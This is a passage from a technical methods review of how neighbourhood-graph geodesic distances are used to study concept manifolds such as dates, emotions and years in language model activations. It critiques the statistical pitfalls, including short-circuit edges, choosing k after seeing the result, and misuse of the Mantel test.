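For the dates, graph distance had a Pearson correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between two dates, counted the shorter way round the year. This rules out a graph that left the loop open at New Year, which would give a correlation of about 0.61 if the dates were evenly spaced. The graph could still contain a short circuit that skips a small part of the year.

The Pearson correlation for graph distances does not show that the graph was needed. On a perfectly round loop, straight-line distances would have a correlation of 0.98 with the calendar. The loop of dates is bent, and cosine similarity stopped matching the calendar for dates far apart, so graph distances may well have done better. But Modell and colleagues assessed cosine similarity with Chatterjee's coefficient, which is 1 whenever one quantity is any exact function of the other, so it can't be compared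 with a Pearson correlation. Reporting the Pearson correlation for straight-line distances would have shown how much the graph contributed.

### Pruning by hand

Modell and colleagues warn that k-NN graphs are prone to short circuits, which cause "enormous errors" in the estimated distances. They add that reasonable estimates often require pruning the graph by hand, and that larger studies would need a more robust method.

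The article does not specify which of its three graphs were pruned, if any, or how the deleted edges were chosen. If edges that crossed the loop of dates were deleted, the calendar may have been used to choose them, which makes the correlations hard to interpret. The article also gives no results for other values of k, which could have shown whether the distances change suddenly near the chosen value.

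### Emotions

Choi and Weber applied Isomap to emotions in two language models, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They asked each model to name the emotion in Reddit comments and kept the activations for correct answers. They used only emotions with at least 100 correct answers, which left 20 for Gemma and 16 for Mistral.

Each point in Choi and Weber's graph is a whole emotion. For each pair, they trained a classifier on the activations to tell the two emotions apart, rather than measuring the distance between activations. By default, they used the classifier's accuracy on unseen examples as the distance, so emotions that are easy to separate count as far apart. They then chose k by trustworthiness, the score described earlier that measures how well a layout preserves each point's neighbours.

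Isomap improved the layout mainly in one dimension, where it raised mean trustworthiness over classical scaling by 0.155 in Gemma and 0.099 in Mistral. With more dimensions, the differences were below 0.03 and sometimes negative. The likely reason is that emotions form a V shape in many psychological models, with neutral at the point and positive and negative emotions along the two arms. Isomap can open the V into a line with neutral in the middle, but in two dimensions the V already fits, so opening it helps little.

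Choi and Weber's other test divided "geodesic" distances from Isomap by "Euclidean" distances from classical scaling. Neither is a length in activation space. The middle 80% of the ratios ran from 1.00 to 1.80 in Gemma and from 0.80 to 1.42 in Mistral. In activation space, a ratio below 1 would be impossible, because a path made of straight segments can't be shorter than the straight line between its ends. But a layout with few dimensions usually shortens distances, and the ratio can fall below 1 if Isomap's distances shrink more than those of classical scaling.

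Rescaling the accuracies before using them as distances can also produce such ratios. Raw accuracies between 0.5 and 1 never do, because any two of them add up to at least 1. In a related analysis, Choi and Weber also used 2 × accuracy − 1, which gives a distance of zero when the classifier does no better than guessing. Suppose the classifier separates anger from annoyance with accuracy 0.6, annoyance from disapproval with 0.6, and anger from disapproval with 0.8. The rescaled distances are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so the path through annoyance has length 0.4, shorter than the direct distance of 0.6.

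Ratios above 1 are weak evidence of a curved manifold for a similar reason. If every pair of emotions had an accuracy of 0.95, the emotions would all be equally far apart and would form no curve. But any pair without an edge would be connected by a path of at least two steps, so its graph distance would be at least 1.9, or twice its direct distance. The Gemma data are not far from this case. Mean accuracy is above 0.9 in all layers, and the participation ratio, which measures how many directions share the variation, is about 17, compared with 19 for twenty equally distant points.

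Choi and Weber describe the nonlinearity as modest and consider straight-line distances adequate for most analysis. They used classical scaling, without a graph, to compare the models with human ratings of how pleasant and how exciting each emotion is. They found significant agreement in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32, so k does not affect the evidence that these models arrange emotions much as people do.

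### Sentences about states of mind

Zhao (2026), in *A Navigable Manifold of Hypothesized Consciousness-Spectrum States in Language Model Representations*, varied k, using values of 10, 15, 20 and 30. Zhao wrote short sentences to express seven states of mind, from "Collapse" to "Unity", and embedded them with four models. Zhao treats this scale as a working hypothesis and does not claim that the models have experiences. The graphs used straight-line distances as edge lengths, and all of them were connected.

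One measure was stretch, the graph distance between two sentences divided by their straight-line distance. At k = 30 the average stretch was between 1.82 and 1.85 in all four models, and it was higher for smaller k. Zhao interprets values above 1 as a sign of non-Euclidean structure, but any pair without a direct edge has a stretch above 1 unless the points on its path lie exactly on a straight line. The earlier example of noisy points on a straight line had a stretch of 1.9 (10 divided by 5.3) with no curvature.

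Stretch was lower within a state than between distant states. One would expect this even without a curved manifold, because sentences about the same state are more often direct neighbours, which have a stretch of exactly 1.

Another measure is the share of points on the shortest path between two sentences about the same state that belong to that state. At k = 30 the averages ranged from 0.78 to 0.97, with the highest values for Unity and Collapse. These averages need a baseline because the two ends of each path always belong to the state, so a path with one point in between scores at least 0.67 and a direct edge scores 1. A larger k tends to raise the score by shortening the paths.

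The edges themselves give clearer evidence. In embeddings from BGE, one of the models, 44% of edges at k = 30 joined sentences about the same state. Random labels would give about 14% if the seven groups were equal in size. This supports the claim that similar sentences are close together, but is only weak evidence about distances across the whole set.

Zhao found that changing k did not alter the overall pattern. Sentences, unlike calendar dates, have no known distances to check against, so the results cannot show which k gives the most accurate distances. Zhao also notes that the data set is small and that missing intermediate sentences may cause abrupt jumps.

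| Study | Points in the graph | k | Results for several k? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modell and colleagues, years | activations for 100 years | 10, the smallest that connects the graph | no |
| Modell and colleagues, dates and colours | embeddings of dates or of colour names | the smallest that connects the graph | no |
| Choi and Weber | 20 emotions in Gemma-2-9B, 16 in Mistral-7B | the value with the highest trustworthiness | yes, for trustworthiness |
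| Zhao | sentences about seven states of mind | 10, 15, 20 and 30 | yes |

### Distances along fitted curves

Other researchers avoid short-circuit edges by fitting a curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked the model questions about days, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each correct answer, reduced them to 64 dimensions and drew a smooth curve through the averages. To measure the distance between two answers, they divided the curve between them into 150 short steps and added up the lengths.

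They compared these distances with the model's behaviour rather than with the calendar. For each answer, they averaged the probabilities the model gave to all possible answers, and fitted a second curve through these averages. The table shows the Pearson correlation between distances along the behaviour curve and two kinds of distance between activations.

| Concept | Averages on the curve | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
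|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 12 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 24 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 91 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Seven weekdays give only 21 distances, so Wurgaft and colleagues added points along the curve between each pair of averages. Distances between points on the same stretch, such as the one between Monday and Thursday, are pieces of a single longer distance. Counting them all would inflate the correlation, so the researchers excluded pairs of points that share a stretch.

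This removes one source of artificial agreement but not every possible one, because the curves for letters and ages both pass through the averages in their known order. The straight-line comparison still shows how much a fitted curve changes the result. Modell and colleagues reported no equivalent figure for their graphs.

The more convincing evidence comes from changing the activations and observing the output. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved an activation along the curve from one weekday to another, the model's most likely answer passed through the days in between. When they moved it in a straight line, probability jumped between days that are not adjacent. Like the success rates in the mazes, this test checks a distance by the results of using it.

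*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) builds on this work with a method that needs no labels. It uses a few hundred facts, each worded in about 21 ways, and does not claim that a true smooth manifold exists, because such data are finite and clustered. The same caution applies to a neighbourhood graph of a few hundred activations, because the curve between the points is an assumption.

### Learning the curve from labels

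A year after the study of years and dates, its first author proposed a method that doesn't use a graph. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) starts from the idea that an activation is a sum of parts, only one of which represents the concept of interest. For example, the activation for "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody" contains information about the song's release date, but also about the band and the kind of work. A k-NN graph of such activations would probably link many works for reasons other than their date.

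The method, called the Manifold Probe, uses the known release dates to find the relevant part. For a work with date z and activation x, it looks for a smooth function f and a linear formula that agree as closely as possible, by minimising the sum over all works of

(f(z) − w·x − b)²,

plus penalties for large weights w and for sharp bends in f. The function must have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect but useless answer. The method then looks for further functions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Finally, it finds the direction u that goes with each function. The estimated curve is

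u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

Modell applied this to Llama 2-7b, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States. Modell used half of each set to fit the curve or surface and the other half to test it. Suitable combinations of the functions distinguished the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, as well as many US states. Changing the model's activations by adding vectors that trace the time curve also shifted the release years it gave for famous works.

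The dates determine where each work belongs on the curve, so no false edge can join distant years. The check is whether the formula also predicts f(z) for works it was not fitted to. This shows which functions of the date a linear formula can recover from the activations but, unlike the 2025 study, does not compare distances along the curve with distances in time.

### Testing proposed shapes

Supervised multidimensional scaling starts with a guess about the shape. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, define the distances that a proposed shape would produce and look for a linear projection W of the activations that reproduces them. For activations xᵢ with labels yᵢ, they minimise the sum over all pairs of

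(‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)².

If the hypothesis is that dates lie on a circle, d is the straight-line distance between two dates on that circle. For a line, d is the difference between their labels. The score is the remaining mismatch, or stress, on activations not used to find W.

Unlike graph distances, this method can test whether a loop looks round in some linear projection of the activations, but it is limited to the shapes the researcher proposes.

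Tiblias and colleagues used it mainly on prompts about time, in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Dates fitted a circle best when the question was about which event came first, but the same dates formed clusters when the question was about seasons. This matters for graph studies too, because the correct reference structure can depend on the question in the prompt.

A logarithmic line fitted the durations best. Tiblias and colleagues caution that this may be because the durations in their prompts were spaced logarithmically. This objection doesn't apply to the twentieth-century years in GPT-2 small, which were one year apart.

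For cities, a sphere had the lowest stress in all three models tested. In Llama-3.2-3B, the stress was about 0.10 for straight-line distances through a globe and 0.12 for distances along its surface. Distance along the surface could still be a good description of how the model arranges cities, because the method measures straight lines after the projection, and no arrangement in flat space reproduces distances along a sphere exactly. Graph distances would be a more natural match for surface distances.

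Tiblias and colleagues also repeated one analysis with shuffled labels. Each label combined an event's duration with its starting day, and the proposed shape was a flat surface. In Llama-3.2-3B the stress was about 0.11 with the real labels and 0.63 with shuffled ones, so the good fit did not come from the method alone. Choosing between rival shapes was harder because their scores were often close. The researchers needed repeated cross-validation and 500 random resamples to identify a best shape for each task, and they suggest that a model may use several shapes at once.

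### Do different models agree on distances?

Models may agree more on which items are neighbours than on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares how vision and language models represent the same items. It compares two kinds of links from which shortest paths could be built, but does not compute the paths. One kind joins each item to its k nearest neighbours. The other forms the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items.

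More capable models tended to share more of both kinds of links, even after a correction for chance agreement. The trend weakened when a shared link counted fully only if its length was also similar in both models. If this holds for the concepts in graph studies, the order of years along a curve should be more consistent across models than their spacing.

How far the lengths disagree depends on how strict the comparison is. You, Jang and colleagues first put the distances in each model on a common scale, then multiplied the value of each shared link by

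exp(−|log(length in model 1) − log(length in model 2)| / τ).

A link that is twice as long in one model as in the other still counts half at the most tolerant setting, τ = 1, but at the strictest, τ = 0.0001, a difference of only 1% makes a link count for almost nothing. The distances could therefore match well enough for most comparisons with a calendar or a map, despite the weak agreement at the strictest setting.

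## Can the graph itself produce agreement with a known order?

A neighbourhood graph builds all its long distances from a few short ones, so it can match a timeline almost perfectly even if the straight-line distances contain no information about distant pairs. Researchers can also create agreement if they choose k, delete edges or rescale the reference after seeing the result.

### Twelve items in a row

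Adding each of 13 perpendicular unit vectors to the next and dividing by √2 gives 12 items. Consecutive items have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and are 1 unit apart. All other pairs have a cosine similarity of 0 and are √2 (about 1.41) units apart, so the first item is as far from the third as from the last.

A radius graph with ε between 1 and 1.41 links each item only to the next, forming a chain. The graph distance from the first item to the last is 11, and the Pearson correlation between graph distance and difference in position is exactly 1 over all 66 pairs. At any larger ε the graph links every pair, and the correlation drops to 0.55.

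A k-NN graph with k = 2 is less predictable. The ten middle items each have two clear nearest neighbours, but an end item has only one. Its second neighbour can be any of ten equally distant items, so tiny differences in the data determine which one it links to.

| Graph | Correlation with the order |
|---|---|
| Chain (ε between 1 and 1.41) | 1.00 |
| k = 2, union rule, each end linked to the item two places away | 0.995 |
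| k = 2, union rule, the two ends linked to each other | 0.60 |
| All pairs linked | 0.55 |

In the chain, 55 of the 66 distances are sums of the other 11, not separate measurements. The perfect correlation means only that the 11 closest pairs are the consecutive ones and are equally far apart. That is strong evidence about the order, because a random order would match with a probability of about 1 in 240 million. But the distance from the first item to the last, which is eleven times the distance from the first to the second, was calculated by adding the 11 steps and was not measured directly.

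The long distances are also sensitive to noise. Suppose noise lengthens the link between the sixth and seventh items to just over 1.41, and the researcher joins the two halves of the chain by the shortest available edge. There are 35 equally short candidates, and the correlation ranges from 0.16 to 0.98 depending on which one the software picks. The straight-line correlation falls only from 0.55 to 0.52.

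### When is it right to add up short distances?

A defender of graph distances would reply that the method is meant to add up short steps. If the activations lie on a curve, straight-line distances between distant points are misleading. The theorem of Modell and colleagues only requires an assumption about nearby values. These 12 vectors could come from a timeline that winds through many dimensions, in which case the chain would give the right distances.

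This reply is correct if the curve exists, but 12 points are too few to show that it does. The chain turns by 90° at every item, while a path through 12 months evenly spaced around a circle turns by only 30°. A circle through three consecutive items has a radius of 0.71. For a curve with bends that tight, the convergence theorem described earlier guarantees 5% accuracy only if edges are shorter than about 0.5, and the shortest edge here has length 1.

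More points could settle the question. Cosine similarity might, for example, fall smoothly with the difference in position d, as 2^(−d²), or in a straight line, as 1 − d/2, until it reaches zero at d = 2. At whole-number positions, the straight-line formula gives exactly the 12 vectors above. The smooth formula gives nearly the same ones, with a similarity of 0.06 instead of 0 between items two places apart. The table shows the length of the chain from the first item to the last as the researcher adds points in between.

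| Points added between neighbours | Smooth fall | Straight-line fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 1 | 12.4 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| 15 | 12.9 | 44.0 |

The length settles at about 12.95 with the smooth fall, but with the straight-line fall it doubles each time the number of steps quadruples, so the curve has no finite length. In the straight-line case, a stretch of the timeline with four times as many data points would look twice as long. Modell and colleagues' theorem excludes this case because it requires similarity to depend smoothly on d² near zero.

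A researcher can write prompts for intermediate values and check whether the chain's total length levels off as these points are added. Each point should be the average activation over many prompts, because noise in the points also makes the chain grow.

Some concepts, such as weekdays, have no obvious intermediate values, so the best evidence comes from changing the model's activations. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moving an activation along a fitted curve made the model's answers pass through the days in between. The researchers also chose 20 output distributions leading gradually from one answer to another and searched for activations that would produce them. The resulting path followed the bends of the activation curve. This supports treating the space between the items as part of a curve, but it is weaker evidence about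 whether lengths along that curve match the calendar.

### Shuffling the labels

An ordinary significance test for a correlation assumes independent observations. Twelve items form 66 pairs, and if each pair counted as an independent observation, a correlation of 0.24 would be significant at the 5% level. With only 12 independent observations, the threshold would be 0.58. For 100 years, which form 4,950 pairs, the threshold is 0.03 if the pairs are counted and 0.20 if the years are.

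The distances in any table are not independent, because each item appears in many pairs. Graph distances are even less independent, because their paths also share edges. The middle link of the 12-item chain is on 36 of the 66 paths, so an error in its length changes 36 distances. Wurgaft and colleagues excluded some pairs from their correlations because their paths overlapped.

The usual remedy is the Mantel test, which Nathan Mantel proposed in 1967 to detect clusters of cancer cases in space and time. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, describe the procedure, which for graph distances works as follows:

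1. Calculate the correlation between the graph distances and the reference distances.
2. Shuffle the labels, so that each node of the graph receives a random year, and calculate the correlation again.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a correlation at least as high as the real one.

Shuffling labels moves each item's whole row and column together, so every shuffled table contains the same distances, with the same shared edges. The test therefore does not assume that pairs are independent.

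For the 12 vectors, only the correct order and its reverse give a correlation of 1, so the p-value is about 1 in 240 million. The straight-line distances have a correlation of only 0.55 but the same p-value, because no other order reaches 0.55 either. Both results depend on the same 11 pairs of neighbours, so the graph raised the correlation without adding evidence.

The straight-line correlation is therefore a useful baseline. If it is as high as the graph's, the graph is unnecessary. If it is much lower, either the manifold bends or the graph distances are long because each point is linked to only a few neighbours, and comparing the two correlations can't show which.

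The gain over straight-line distance can also be small. Kendiukhov (2026), in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, computed both kinds of distance from the activations of a model trained on gene activity and used them to identify pairs of genes in which one regulates the other. Geodesic distances improved the score by 0.013, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect identification scores 1.

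Small sets limit the Mantel test in two ways. The seven days of the week have 5,040 possible orders, but 14 of them (the rotations and reflections of the usual order) give the same distances around the loop, so even a perfect loop can't have a p-value below 1 in 360. The test can also miss moderate relationships. Quilodrán, Currat and Montoya-Burgos (2023), in *Benchmarking the Mantel test and derived methods for testing association*, simulated two quantities with a correlation of 0.5 and converted each into a table of distances. The test detected the relationship in 15% of simulations with 10 items, 47% with 25 and 98% with 100.

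### Choices made after seeing the result

Suppose 12 unit vectors are all perpendicular to one another. Every pair is 1.41 apart, so the vectors have no order. If a researcher links every pair and then deletes each edge between items more than one place apart in the calendar, the remaining edges form a chain whose path distances have a correlation of 1 with calendar distances. A Mantel test on this graph gives a p-value of 1 in 240 million, although the order comes entirely from the deletions.

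The test fails because it shuffles labels on a graph that the researcher has already fitted to the real labels. The same pruning would have produced a perfect chain for any other order. If the researcher repeats the pruning inside every shuffle, using the shuffled calendar, every shuffle also gives a correlation of 1, and the p-value is correctly 1.

Nobody would prune this heavily, but choosing the k with the highest correlation is a milder version of the same mistake. The review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) calls this double dipping, which means using the same data to choose a question and to answer it. It traces warnings about the practice to the 1940s and says it is still common. According to *The random analyst* (2026), fixing the selection rule in advance does not solve the problem, because the data still determine which analysis the rule selects. Chance fluctuations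 that lead to a particular k being chosen also raise its reported correlation.

*Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) measured the effect for prediction models, using data with no real relationship. When researchers chose the best of several models and then shuffled labels for that model alone, the test gave false positives 10% of the time with four candidates and 24% with eight. Repeating the model choice in every shuffle reduced these rates to 3.3% and 4.0%. The increase in false positives might be smaller when choosing among neighbouring values of k, because their graphs are similar, but it would not disappear.

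Correcting for the choice of k takes little computation, because the graph distances at each k do not depend on the labels and the researcher computes them only once. For each shuffle of the labels, the researcher finds the highest correlation over all the values of k considered, and compares the highest correlation from the real labels with these shuffled results. Correcting for pruning that uses the labels takes more computation, because the pruning changes the shortest paths in every shuffle. A researcher can't realistically repeat pruning by hand thousands of times, so this test requires a written pruning rule.

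Studies of language models already use such corrections for other choices. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) searches 1,089 candidate places in a model for the one that best represents demographic identity, and compares the best correlation with the best from each shuffle. It also selects places using three prompt templates and reports their scores on a held-out fourth as its main results. Choi and Weber rotated and rescaled their layout of emotions, which did not use a graph, to fit human ratings, and repeated the fit in each of 2,000 shuffles.

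Rescaling the reference is another choice to repeat or test separately. A researcher who can use any increasing scale can make every chain in the right order fit perfectly by setting each year's new value to its graph distance from the first year. A formula such as the logarithmic scale for years is far less flexible, but choosing it after seeing the distances still favours a good fit.

*Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2021) recommends fitting adjustable parameters on some items and testing them on others. It splits the items into three groups when there are at least 12, and five when there are at least 40. With 100 years, each test group has 20 years and 190 distances, but with 12 months it has four months and six distances. The test is easy to pass on a smooth curve, even with 100 years, because most test years lie between years used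 for fitting. A test of the same scale on another model would be harder to pass by chance.

Another option is to choose k using separate data. New prompts remove the effect of luck, but they would not help with the C-shaped curve described earlier, where k determines whether the graph is a line or a ring. The value of k also does not carry over to a different number of points, because ten neighbours among 50 points on a curve reach twice as far as ten among 100.

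Reporting the correlation at every k shows readers how much it depends on k. But a correlation that stays stable over a wide range of neighbourhood sizes is weak support, since the 12 vectors give a correlation of exactly 1 for every ε from 1 to 1.41.

A related mistake is to order activations with a graph and then test which neurons change along that order. The neurons' own values determined the order, so some will appear to change along it even in pure noise. *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (2022) describes the same problem in biology, where the tutorials for two popular software packages contain versions of it.

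### When both quantities change smoothly

The Mantel test is known to give too many false positives when both quantities vary smoothly, which matters when researchers compare a model with anything other than the plain calendar. Guillot and Rousset simulated two unrelated quantities that each varied smoothly across a map, as temperature and rainfall do. At a nominal 5% level, the false-positive rate was 25% to 40% with 50 sites when the variation was smoothest, and up to 55% with 200 sites. In a more realistic example, with real elevations from 196 places in Cameroon and simulated infection rates, it was 27.5%.

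The failure occurs because shuffling destroys the smoothness of one quantity. Two smooth quantities often correlate by chance over large areas, but they rarely do once one of them has been shuffled. The shuffled correlations are therefore too close to zero, which makes the real one look exceptional. The partial Mantel test, which is meant to control for distance on the map, had nearly the same error rate.

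Quilodrán and colleagues found that the test remains valid if only one of the two quantities is smooth. They also simulated two unrelated species, each with 12 populations arranged in a row. The test found too many relationships between the species' genetic distances when both species migrated between neighbouring populations, but not when only one did.

Comparing activations with calendar distance is a safer use, because the hypothesis to reject is that the labels are unrelated to the positions. But suppose a model's graph distances between months match differences in temperature. Both follow the seasons, so the match could arise even if the model represents only the time of year. The same problem applies to comparing graph distances between cities with any quantity that varies smoothly across a country.

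One fix is to shift the labels instead of shuffling them. Moving the whole series of monthly temperatures forward by one month, then two, and so on, keeps it smooth. With 12 months there are only 12 positions, so the p-value can't fall below 1/12, or about 8%. Daily data would allow 365 positions. *Testing the Mantel statistic with a spatially‐constrained permutation procedure* (2019) proposes constrained shuffles for spatial data.

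Similar spelling can also cause agreement. A model might place 1995 and 1996 together because they share three digits, not because of what they mean. If the decades of a century were in the right order but the years within each decade were in random order, Spearman's coefficient for the century would still be about 0.99, and Kendall's would be about 0.91. For GPT-2 small, Modell and colleagues reported a Spearman coefficient of just over 0.99 and a Kendall coefficient of 0.97. The Kendall coefficient is therefore better evidence of order within decades, though neither coefficient measures the spacing between years.

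Shuffling years only within their decades would test this directly. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses a comparable pair of tests for hierarchies of 15 concepts. Shuffling labels across the whole vocabulary tests whether the right concepts are in the hierarchy, and shuffling them within each hierarchy tests whether their arrangement matters.

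Stricter comparisons can remove much of an apparent result. Kendiukhov used an AI system to propose and test 141 hypotheses about gene models. Of the 111 in a single family, about 27 passed their first test, but fewer than 15 passed the strictest one. One hypothesis was that the activations form loops. In lung tissue, 11 of 12 layers had significantly more loop structure than activations with shuffled features. But when Kendiukhov rewired the k-NN graph at random, keeping each node's number of neighbours, none of 24 tests was significant. The loops might be a general product of such graphs rather than evidence about which genes are neighbours.

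### Which edges and points does the result depend on?

A graph can also hide real agreement. One short edge between 1900 and 1999 can lower the correlation from 1 to about 0.6 even if the years are in perfect order, as in the earlier example of a line joined at its ends. A low correlation is therefore not good evidence that a model lacks a timeline. The straight-line baseline would not reveal the error here, because the two ends are also close in straight-line distance.

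Deleting edges one at a time can reveal whether a single edge strongly affects the correlation. The researcher removes an edge, recomputes all the distances and the correlation, and puts the edge back. On large graphs, starting with the edges that lie on the most shortest paths saves time. A graph of 100 points with k = 10 has at most 1,000 edges, few enough to test them all. In the example, deleting the edge from 1900 to 1999 raises the correlation to 1, while deleting any other edge changes it little if each year has links to several others.

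If deleting an edge changes the correlation a lot, the result depends on that edge, but the edge may still be correct. Deleting the correct edge from December to January in a yearly cycle, for example, would cause a similar change. Keeping whichever deletions raise the correlation would be another way of fitting the graph to the reference.

Two kinds of graph need a different check. If a graph has a group of false edges, the researcher has to delete them all at once. In a simple chain, deleting any edge disconnects the graph, so it is more informative to reconnect the pieces with each of the next-shortest edges in turn and report the range of correlations. For the middle link of the 12 vectors, that range was 0.16 to 0.98.

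Resampling instead estimates how much the result would vary with other items from the same concept. Schütt and colleagues draw items at random with replacement and leave out the distances between copies of the same item. They resample items instead of pairs because all the distances from one item vary together.

Their method works directly on a finished table of graph distances, but rebuilding the graph from each sample causes problems. A sample of 12 drawn with replacement from 12 items contains fewer than eight distinct items on average, which would break most chains. Copies also take up places among the k nearest neighbours, so at k = 2, three copies of one item would have only each other as nearest neighbours.

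It is better to rebuild the graph from random subsets drawn without replacement. If each subset contains half the points, a given false edge can appear in only about a quarter of the subsets, since both of its ends must be present. Distances that are much longer in most subsets than in the full graph suggest such an edge. Halving k as well keeps the edges from becoming longer and creating new short circuits.

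The wording of the prompts is a second source of variation. Schütt and colleagues study brain recordings, where the results vary with both the people and the images shown to them. Resampling both at once counts the measurement noise three times. They correct the variance by combining three estimates:

2 × (variance from resampling people + variance from resampling images) − variance from resampling both.

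A study could apply the same formula to a language model, with prompt wordings in place of people and years in place of images, if the study uses every wording with every year.
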